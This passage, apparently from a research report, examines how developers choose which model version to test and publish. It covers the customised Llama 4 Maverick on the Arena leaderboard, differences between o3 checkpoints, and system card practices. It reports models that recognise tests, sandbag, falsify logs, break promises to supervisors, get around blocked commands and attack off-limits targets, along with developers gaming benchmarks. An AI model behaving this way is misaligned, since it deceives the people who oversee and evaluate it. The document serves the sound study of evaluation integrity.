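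Private testing also gives a provider training data, because it sees the prompts that users send to its models. Cohere's share of the Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Some of this data matches later prompts, as 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with answers judged by another AI model, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly. A gain from training on Arena data doesn't fade as more votes come in, whereas a lucky score does.

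Arena scores can also go out of date. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models named only 47. The share of questions in languages other than English also rose, from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a similar shift in questions changed the ranking. A retired model's score is in effect a point-in-time evaluation, since it reflects the questions people asked while the model was in use.

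### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", as quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. That version, which ranked second, was different from the model that people could download.

After users raised questions, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena's operators said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then scored the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Skila AI, a news site and a weaker source,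 reports that it ranked 32nd.

Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality" and said that it often tries out different variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had included the word "experimental" in the model's name, but had not said that the score did not apply to the model it was releasing for free.

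In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks to raise the scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is the closest thing to inside testimony, but LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta's AI work, and the quoted remarks don't identify who made the decision. Still, they describe deliberate selection, which outsiders could not establish from the scores alone.

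Luck in the voting can explain little of Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. The customised version had a style that voters liked and that the released version lacked. Maverick therefore resembles the case where Heron's developer sends one candidate to the testers and releases another. Singh and colleagues could not determine how much Meta gained by choosing among its 27 variants, because they had no access to the private scores.

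### The operators' reply

LMArena's operators disputed most of the paper's conclusions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they objected that the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena data, put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed real differences between variants with measurement error. It argues that finding the variant voters really prefer is part of a leaderboard's job, and that only the measurement error produces bias.

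The formula for the best of several scores offers a rough check. Suppose the variants are identical, every battle is evenly matched and there are no ties. The best variant's score will then be too high by the following average amounts:

| Private variants | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
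| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The operators' figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table, so they were right that luck alone does not add 100 points. They were less convincing in calling the effect minimal, because places near the top of the board are only about three points apart, and 11 points is a difference of three or four places.

Their argument that fresh votes remove the bias is sound in principle, but how quickly depends on what the Arena does with the old votes. If it counts old and new votes together, the 13 points gained by choosing among 27 variants after 3,000 votes fall to about 8 after another 2,000 votes, and to about 3 after another 9,000. If it discards the votes from before the choice, the bias disappears at once. The Arena has sometimes restarted the count. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it rescored Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards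 using only votes from 1 July onward.

The two sides also disagreed about access. The operators replied that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. They added that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's private variants on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment and that Cohere had entered none before. The operators also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants. That suggests the earlier text had left this unclear, and a small provider could easily have missed it.

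On training data, the operators pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the 112% gain there (from 23.5% to 49.9%) does not imply an equal gain on the Arena. ArenaHard results do, however, track the Arena's ranking closely. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but not how it affects the live ranking.

Banning private tests would not remove the incentive to submit several versions. Hays and colleagues assume that every model a provider submits becomes public, and prove that submitting copies can still benefit the provider, because each copy gets its own random set of votes. In their simulations with Arena data, some models rose substantially when one or a few copies were added. They mention checkpoints from the same training run as a likely source of near-copies. Their remedy is to have each provider rank its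 own models. If the votes contradict the provider's order, those models all receive the lowest of their scores. An extra copy then helps little, because a lucky score for a model that the provider ranked lower no longer counts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports another method, which is to add irrelevant models to such a leaderboard, and finds that this can raise a chosen model's place.

### The Arena's rules after 2025

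The operators adopted some of the proposed reforms. In a mid-2025 update to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models from June and to release all votes behind the public leaderboard from July. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) treated the score of a model first tested in private as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after its release.

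Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, includes a rule aimed at the Maverick problem. A provider may publish a model's score up to two weeks before general release if the model is already available on the Arena. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Written confirmation is required only for these early scores. For other privately tested models, the safeguard is the preliminary label.

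The latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules but drops a sentence that had let providers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. Once a public model enters testing, its provider can no longer stop the test or withhold the score, but the provider of an unreleased model may withdraw it at any time, and the result stays private.

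Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but the Arena has adopted neither. Providers may test as many variants as its systems can handle, and the policy doesn't require them to disclose the number. Readers in 2026 still can't tell whether a new model at the top of the board was the provider's only entry or the best of thirty. The Arena also has a financial interest in private testing because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, puts the number of pre-release tests at more than 300.

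### What carries over to safety tests

The Arena cases show that providers choose among model snapshots when the rules allow it and a high rank benefits them, and that a large company published a score for one version while releasing another. They aren't evidence that any developer has done this with a safety test. Safety tests take place under different conditions, some of which make this more likely and others less likely.

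Every extra point on the Arena can benefit a developer, because it may lift a model past a competitor. Safety tests more often have a threshold, and a developer whose model passes comfortably gains little from a better score. The temptation to pick the best of several results would be strongest near the threshold. A provider can enter another variant on the Arena at little expense, but an expert assessment takes days or weeks of scarce labour, so few developers could order ten and keep the best. Automated refusal tests are more like the Arena, because a developer can run them overnight on every candidate.

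Outsiders would find selection much harder to detect in safety testing. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because anyone could query them on a public website, and the Arena could rescore Maverick because Meta had released the weights. Candidates for a safety test normally stay inside the company, and outsiders often lack the dangerous prompts or the access needed to repeat the test. The lack of a known case like Maverick's in safety testing is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

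The leaderboard operators' best defence, that new votes correct a lucky score over time, doesn't apply to a safety test that is run only once, before release. A version customised for the test, such as one trained to refuse far more requests than customers would tolerate, would cause a larger error than luck, as Maverick's customised version did on the leaderboard.

Public rankings have begun to cover safety as well. On 8 October 2026 the Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses records of real sessions of models working with tools to rank them on failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A high rank could attract customers, as it does on the original leaderboard. If providers can privately test unreleased variants on the index, they will be able to choose the one with the best alignment score, though the Arena could check that score against new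 sessions after release.

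## How much behaviour changes between checkpoints of one training run

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that checkpoints from one training run can differ by much more than chance variation in test results, so a developer could gain by choosing which one to submit for testing. Many of the largest differences come from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a grader, usually a program, scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

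### Test awareness in OpenAI's o3

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developers. They tested checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. The alignment tests they used check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The share of cases in which o3's written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% early in this period to 20.6% by the end.

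OpenAI examined the rise further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). The training had not included alignment tests, and on capability tests the same measure stayed at zero throughout. OpenAI gives no error range for the two percentages, but even with only 50 independent samples per checkpoint, chance would rarely produce such a rise. It is less certain that another training run would show a rise of the same size. OpenAI writes that newer runs also show more reasoning about grading and oversight as training goes on, but gives no figures.

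A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers edited models' written reasoning and found that scheming increased when they removed remarks about being evaluated and decreased when they added such remarks. A later checkpoint could therefore look safer only because it recognises more tests. During o3's capability training, however, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose on many of the alignment tests, even as the model's awareness of being tested grew.

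Safety training then changed o3's behaviour a great deal, but in different directions on different tests. In Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to falsify records that exceed a limit, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of samples at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released o3. Sandbagging QA measures whether the model underperforms on purpose when it learns that a high score will block its deployment, and the rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A system card that reported only one of these tests could make either version look safer, depending on the test.

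OpenAI saw reasoning about rewards increase again when it gave safety-trained models further capability training, though it has not studied this in depth. A safety test run between the two stages would miss that increase.

### Reward-seeking at four checkpoints

A model that tells the truth because its developer wants honesty behaves just like one that tells the truth because honesty scores well, as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that prefers one kind of behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences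 swapped. If the behaviour appears at rate R₁ in the copy whose documents say the grader wants it, and at rate R₂ in the other copy, then

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference over the other party's. The logarithms give a change from 90% to 98% more weight than one from 50% to 58%, since a rate near 100% can't rise much further.

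The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style habits, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks, collecting about 300 answers per copy on each set. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average gap grew for every pair that included the grader, with an estimated probability of 1.000 that the increase was real. It changed little for the other pairs. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two, and the researchers could not identify why.

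Another test measured honesty at an early and a late checkpoint. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
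| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so sampling error is roughly 3 to 6 points either way, far too little to explain the change. In the table, the early checkpoint looks safer with the first set of documents and the late one looks safer with the second, so a tester's choice between them would depend on which set they used.

These error ranges don't cover all of the method's weaknesses. The method measures altered copies of each checkpoint, and the additional training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four task sets it failed to show that a model trained to please users preferred users to the grader. The o3 results also come from a single training run.

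*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, o3 checkpoints received an instruction and a hint that the grader would reward something else. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model did.

All the intermediate checkpoints in these experiments predate o3's safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. The results show how much training can change a model's behaviour, but two candidates for release would probably differ less.

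### Refusals and jailbreaks in smaller models

Researchers can train small open models many times, so they can compare the effect of different training with the effect of chance.

Changes in training can have large effects on safety behaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained two versions of one base model, one on tasks alone and one with an added reward for staying within its permissions. When permissions were restricted, the base model completed its tasks safely in 72.9% of attempts, the task-trained version in 25.0% and the safety-trained version in 91.7%. Each rate is based on 48 attempts and is uncertain by about 8 to 13 points, but the gaps between them are larger. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), leaving safety prompts and safety rewards out of reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B's final safety score by 13.2 points, but by only 1.4 points for a version that had received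 safety training earlier.

An early checkpoint can be a poor guide to a later one. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three Qwen models of different sizes showed no gap on a measure of harmful behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning but diverged substantially by the end. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took branches of one pre-training run that differed only in their last stretch of text and gave them identical post-training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the branches refused similarly after the first step of post-training but differently after all of it, so a refusal test after the first step would not have revealed the later difference.

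The size of a difference between checkpoints also depends on the test setup. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) compared three successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 models by putting examples of earlier compliance into the prompt. Adding harmless examples made the first checkpoint comply with more harmful requests but hardly affected the later two.

Differences due to chance are smaller. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same training five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Even a single checkpoint gives varying results. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), refusal decisions flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 7.8% at the lowest randomness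 setting and 19.4% at the highest tested.

The most thorough comparison is by Chang and colleagues, who trained 150 models with a billion parameters each. They did three pre-training runs on each of 25 collections of data, then made two safety-trained versions of each resulting model that differed only in the order of the safety-training examples. They tested every model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a trick meant to get past the model's refusal. For two models from the same pre-training run, the rates at which each prompt succeeded had a correlation of 0.984, after correction for sampling noise. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811.

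These correlations can serve as ρ in the formula for the best of several scores, to the extent that luck comes from which prompts are drawn. The factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.13 for models that share a pre-training run and 0.43 for models that don't. A developer choosing among reshuffled versions of one model can therefore gain very little from this luck.

Real differences between reshuffled versions are also modest. The order of the safety-training examples accounted for 19% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points as scored by the researchers' automated judge. The best of ten reshuffled versions would therefore fail about 3 points less often than average. The average failure rate was 53% as scored by the automated judge and 28% after correcting for its errors. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, for which the figures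 may differ.

Models with similar average rates can have different weaknesses. Of 91 ways of wrapping a request, the most effective was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run and in 27% of pairs that shared only their data. A developer that fixes the attacks found on the tested version therefore can't assume it has fixed the worst ones on the version it releases.

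### A controlled case from intrusion detection

Research on detecting computer break-ins shows that the rule for picking a checkpoint can change a comparison when everything else stays fixed. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited systems that learn the normal activity among a computer's programs, files and network connections and raise an alarm when activity departs from it. They found that four released systems used the test's correct answers to choose which version or setting to report.

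To measure the effect, they trained two of these systems, Orthrus and Velox, 40 times each on each of two datasets, and scored seven checkpoints from each training run. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more attacks with fewer false alarms. They then applied different selection rules to the same checkpoints.

| Dataset and system | Checkpoint with the best test score | Checkpoint that suited the other 39 trainings | Final checkpoint |
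| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Picking by test score raised the averages by 0.16 to 0.33 over the final checkpoint. The order of the two systems stayed the same on each dataset, but Orthrus's lead on CADETS was 0.19 under one rule and 0.10 under the other. The middle column shows the results of using, for each training, an earlier checkpoint that suited the other 39. This should have helped if training had simply gone on too long, but it did hardly better than taking the last checkpoint. Most of the gain came from choosing, for each training, the checkpoint that happened to score well on this test.

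In a separate comparison using simpler inputs, the rule for picking checkpoints affected the apparent winner's margin even more. One design had a large lead when Moon and colleagues picked checkpoints by their error on normal activity, but almost none under the other two rules. A software fault affected one of the designs, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better. The effect was usually smaller elsewhere. Across all 30 configurations in the audit, using the final checkpoint lowered the typical score by only 0.032. A safety team that tests seven checkpoints and reports the best has the same freedom to choose as these researchers.

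### Apollo Research's case for training-run assessments

Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that testing final checkpoints is not enough to assess scheming, although always testing the final one would remove the freedom to choose a checkpoint. In its account, a scheming model evades detection only if it avoids visible misbehaviour wherever its developers could catch it and its reasoning is too obscure for them to work out what it would do in other situations. A model might acquire hidden aims before it meets both conditions, so tests in the middle of training could find a warning sign that has vanished by the end.

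Apollo Research therefore proposes that outsiders assess training runs, with three possible levels of access. The least intrusive is testing intermediate checkpoints. The developer can run the outsiders' tests and send back the results, or let them query the checkpoints directly so they can follow up on anything odd. Something similar already happens on a small scale. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that compared each model with earlier checkpoints.

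At the second level, outsiders inspect the training data, including the tasks, the rewards and the model's recorded attempts. A checkpoint test can show that a model deceives its graders in an artificial scenario, but only the training records can show whether it did so in training and earned rewards for it. The records may also reveal the cause, which matters because a faulty dataset is easier to repair than an incentive spread over hundreds of tasks. Because this data is commercially sensitive, Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also run the outsiders' search instructions itself and return only scores.

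The third level is a review of the developer's decisions, based on the log of interventions described earlier. Such a review exposes fewer trade secrets, but Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet knows how much intervention is too much.

If the developer runs the proposed tests, it may also choose which checkpoints to include, and it could skip the part of the run where the sign was strongest. Fixing the test intervals before training begins would help, provided the schedule also covers abandoned branches.

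Apollo Research expects no delay to releases, because assessors can work during training instead of waiting for the final version. That is plausible for collecting evidence, but if the assessors find something serious in the last weeks, the developer must either postpone the release or go ahead without resolving it. Apollo Research also suggests separating the first assessments from the release schedule. That would avoid delays, but those assessments couldn't inform the decision to release. Apollo Research plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

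### Cured or hidden

The case for testing intermediate checkpoints depends on how often warning signs fade because the model has become better at concealing them. Apollo Research thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training than at the end, but says it is "very uncertain" about this. If training usually removes the fault, a warning from an intermediate checkpoint is mostly a false alarm, because the final model no longer has the fault.

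In the test where o3 falsified logs less often, its reasoning about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples. OpenAI writes that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have stopped writing such reasoning down, and that it can't yet tell which. In another test, which gives the model an impossible coding task, the same kind of reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, so safety training didn't remove it everywhere.

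OpenAI trained a version of o3 against scheming, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 sets of tests unlike those used in training. In conversations resembling real use, its rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two results come from different methods and aren't directly comparable, but one explanation OpenAI considers for the smaller drop is that the model recognised the artificial tests more easily.

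In the discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter argued that OpenAI probably hadn't trained on anything like the hint experiment, so the released o3's better behaviour there must be mostly genuine. The reply was that the released model still cheats on some tasks, and that part of its improvement comes from recognising which situations are traps. The model may both cheat less in general and behave better when it recognises a trap.

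### Why repeated fixes amount to selection

Repeatedly trying fixes until a fault disappears from tests can select for fixes that only hide it. As an invented example, suppose that half of all fixes for Heron's visible faults cure the fault, a tenth only hide it, and the rest visibly fail. After each failure, the engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and try another fix until the fault disappears from their tests. Hidden faults pass the same tests as cured ones, so one in six of the fixes they keep will have only hidden a fault. After five separate faults, the chance that at least one remains hidden is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%.

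Training can have a similar effect without any decision by the engineers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of automated judges that supply the reward in safety training, distinguishes two ways the harm a judge misses can change. Suppose Heron gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts, and the judge catches 80 of those answers and misses 20. Training against the judge might reduce these to 8 caught and 15 missed. The paper calls this concentration, because total harm falls but the judge misses a larger share of what remains. If training instead left 8 caught and 30 missed, the paper would call it escape, because the amount of missed harm has grown.

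| Heron, per 1,000 dangerous prompts | Judge's count | True count | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| After, with concentration | 8 | 23 | 65% |
| After, with escape | 8 | 38 | 79% |

The judge's count shows a tenfold improvement in both cases, but the true improvement is about fourfold in the first and less than threefold in the second. Heron has still become safer, but the judge's count has become less reliable, so the study measures the remaining harm with two other judges, which are not part of the reward.

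A developer can protect its safety tests in the same way, by keeping some of them out of the training loop. That protection wears off if engineers respond to the results. OpenAI describes how misbehaviour caught in real use becomes a new test, and developers then try to improve the model's results on it. The company says it has become "significantly more cautious about overfitting" to tests of this kind.

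## What developers' records show about the version and date tested

To find out which snapshot a developer tested and when, an outsider must start with the system card. Ideally the card would list the checkpoint tested, how it differed from the released model, the date of each test, how long outside testers had, and any later changes. Recent cards give some of these details for some tests.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with its most capable public model at the time. The card covers work by outside testers, including Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, which tests how well models resist attacks. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describe tests on unfinished versions.

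| Test | Version tested | Information on timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4 | An early snapshot | Before later safety training |
| One check on Claude Opus 4.6 | Two partly trained snapshots, the final one and another variant | Partly during training |
| Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | A "near-final, representative version" | Three days of testing |
| AI Security Institute on how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra | "Astra" | A "limited amount of testing time" |
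| Gray Swan on GPT-6 Astra | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Attacks collected earlier in 2026 |
| OpenAI on how GPT-6 Astra reacts to blocked actions | Astra without the surrounding safeguards | Tests built after training ended |

### Which version the testers had

OpenAI calls the version that Apollo Research tested representative, but its account of that work doesn't explain what changed before release. How much this matters depends on the training done in between. Chang and colleagues found that reordering a small model's safety examples changed its failure rate by only a few points, whereas reinforcement learning changed o3's behaviour a great deal. A developer could call a model "near-final" before either kind of change.

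Testing an early version can also make a model look worse than the version the public gets. Apollo Research found so much deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in the system card, attributed much of the behaviour to the snapshot obeying harmful standing instructions too readily, and wrote that later training had reduced the problem. The early test was useful because it left time to fix the problem, but it couldn't show that the fix had worked. For that, Anthropic relied on its own tests of later versions.

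The Claude Opus 4.6 check raises a different problem because evidence from four versions may not describe any one of them. Suppose Heron's developer pools equal numbers of answers from four snapshots, which deceive users at rates of 6%, 4%, 1% and 1%, and releases the last. The pooled rate is 3%, three times the released model's. If the rates were instead 1%, 1%, 4% and 4%, the pooled rate would be 2.5%, which understates the released model's 4%. Reporting each snapshot separately would avoid both errors and show whether deception was increasing.

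OpenAI reports that as Astra's training progressed, the model's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded or monitored slightly more often, though the increase varied between datasets. It also reports that Astra became better at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning during reinforcement learning. Both trends affect how much a reader can trust the final model's good behaviour in tests.

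Even tests of the final weights can understate a model's dangerous abilities, because safety training teaches the model to refuse. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as highly capable in biology. A developer that published only the first figure could truthfully have reported a score below the warning level.

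The instructions given to a model also affect its behaviour. OpenAI measured how often models caused harm, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, during simulated office work, with and without a policy on when to ask for approval.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| With the approval policy, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

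Astra is safer than the older model in both rows, but its advantage is half as large in the setup that users get. The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect in one of the AI Security Institute's tests, which simulated a difficult hacking exercise with internet access left on. Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The Institute cautions that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that the Institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the results.

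A fixed rule for test settings makes it harder to choose flattering settings afterwards. OpenAI describes such a rule in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. It ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort available to users, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. The rule is sensible, but the safety results may not hold at high effort.

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. It also advises against comparing most scores across cards, because the policies, test sets and graders change. Readers therefore can't reliably reconstruct a model's history by comparing successive cards.

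### How long the testers had

Apollo Research had three days with Astra, two of them with high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. That was long enough for a lot of automated testing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The sampling error on Astra's rate was only about 0.08 percentage points either way, so more runs of the same task would have added little.

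Apollo Research had much less time to find out why the rate was low. It tested Astra in six environments. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the limited time, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Investigating further would have required new scenarios that Astra wouldn't recognise as tests.

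The AI Security Institute ran short of time when testing the same model, Astra. It measured how well Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down its reasoning, and how well it could control that reasoning, but it could not complete tests of the model using tools. The Institute makes no claim about whether Astra could evade a monitor in practice, which those tests would have come closer to showing.

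The *Financial Times* reported similar time pressure at OpenAI in April 2025. According to a summary in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, employees worried about the speed of releases and did not have enough time to complete tests properly. The newspaper reported that testing that once took months now took days. Former employees also criticised the company for running safety tests on earlier checkpoints than those it released. OpenAI replied that the tested checkpoints were practically identical to the released models, and that automation had made its testing faster.

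The claim about automation is plausible given Apollo Research's 10,000 runs, but it applies only to tests that already exist. Outsiders could check the other claim, which is factual, if OpenAI described the training between the two checkpoints or ran a sample of the tests on both. Without either, it is about as credible as the former employees' criticism, because both sides had inside knowledge of the models and reasons to present them as they did.

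Testers' accounts in Axios show that by July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond one company. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed short testing windows and limited access on the voluntary basis of the arrangement. Developers choose whether to share an unreleased model, so testers "have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testers may also be reluctant to complain in public, and the published record would understate the problem.

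A staged release can give testers more time, as it did with GPT-5.6. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. In a card for this preview, OpenAI wrote that testing would continue in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, 13 days later, and gives the models the same capability ratings as the preview card. The extra testing may have confirmed those ratings, or it may have been too short to change them.

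### Late cards and changing cards

Some developers release a model before they publish its card. In May 2025 Tom's Guide reported that safety reports were often missing at launch and could take months to appear, and that some developers skipped them. xAI, the maker of Grok, had just missed its own deadline for a safety report.

A card published after release may describe tests that the developer finished before release. It may also include tests from the following weeks, when the developer already knew which faults users had found and could decide which results to add. Suppose Heron's card appears in mid-November and reports a 1% failure rate. That figure could have informed the decision to release Heron on 1 October only if the test came before the decision, and readers can't tell from the card's publication date whether it did.

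In 2025, OpenAI responded to such criticism by publishing a web page of safety results that it promised to update periodically, since system cards describe a model only at launch. More recently, it has added change logs to the cards. The log for GPT-6 Astra lists six changes in the first 26 days. Some only add material, such as appendices on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Two log entries affect how to read the results. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. The log doesn't show the old scores, so a reader needs a saved copy of the original card to see whether the error had raised them. On 9 September OpenAI removed a chart that compared measures of reasoning about grading, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. That may well be the whole reason, but a reader would need a saved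 copy to judge. Both entries are still clearly better than silent edits, which would have left readers unaware of the changes.

OpenAI may have only recently started including change logs in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, opens without one, while the GPT-5.6 card and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have one. Alternatively, the GPT-5.5 card may have had no changes to list.

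Model names are a poor guide to which document applies. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, despite its different version number, and lists an update for GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October. Someone checking a claim about Luna would need to read an appendix to Astra's card and at least one later update.

### Whether the test items were new

The date a test was built can matter as much as the date it was run, because a model can't have been trained on a test that didn't exist yet. OpenAI states that it built two of its Astra tests after training was complete.

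In one test, a second AI model has just blocked a command as unsafe, and the tested model must decide how to proceed. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In the other test, the working environment creates the obstacle, for example by denying access to a file. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

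But a comparison can be unfair even when the test items are new. OpenAI built several of its other test sets from prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and such a set favours a new model even if it is no safer. Suppose two versions of Heron are tested on 2,000 prompts. Each consistently fails on its own 40, and 20 of those prompts are on both lists. On a test made up of the old version's 40 failures, the old version fails every prompt and the new one fails half. The new version looks twice as safe, although the two are equally safe on the full set.

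OpenAI acknowledges this for one set of jailbreak prompts, writing that it expects older models to score lower because attackers designed the prompts to defeat them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That guards against Astra having learned the attacker's habits, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

The same caution applies to a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left an easier target nearby that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI writes that it had not trained Astra on scenarios built to match this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Choosing a scenario because earlier models failed in a similar one gives the new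 model some advantage, but that probably can't explain the whole difference.

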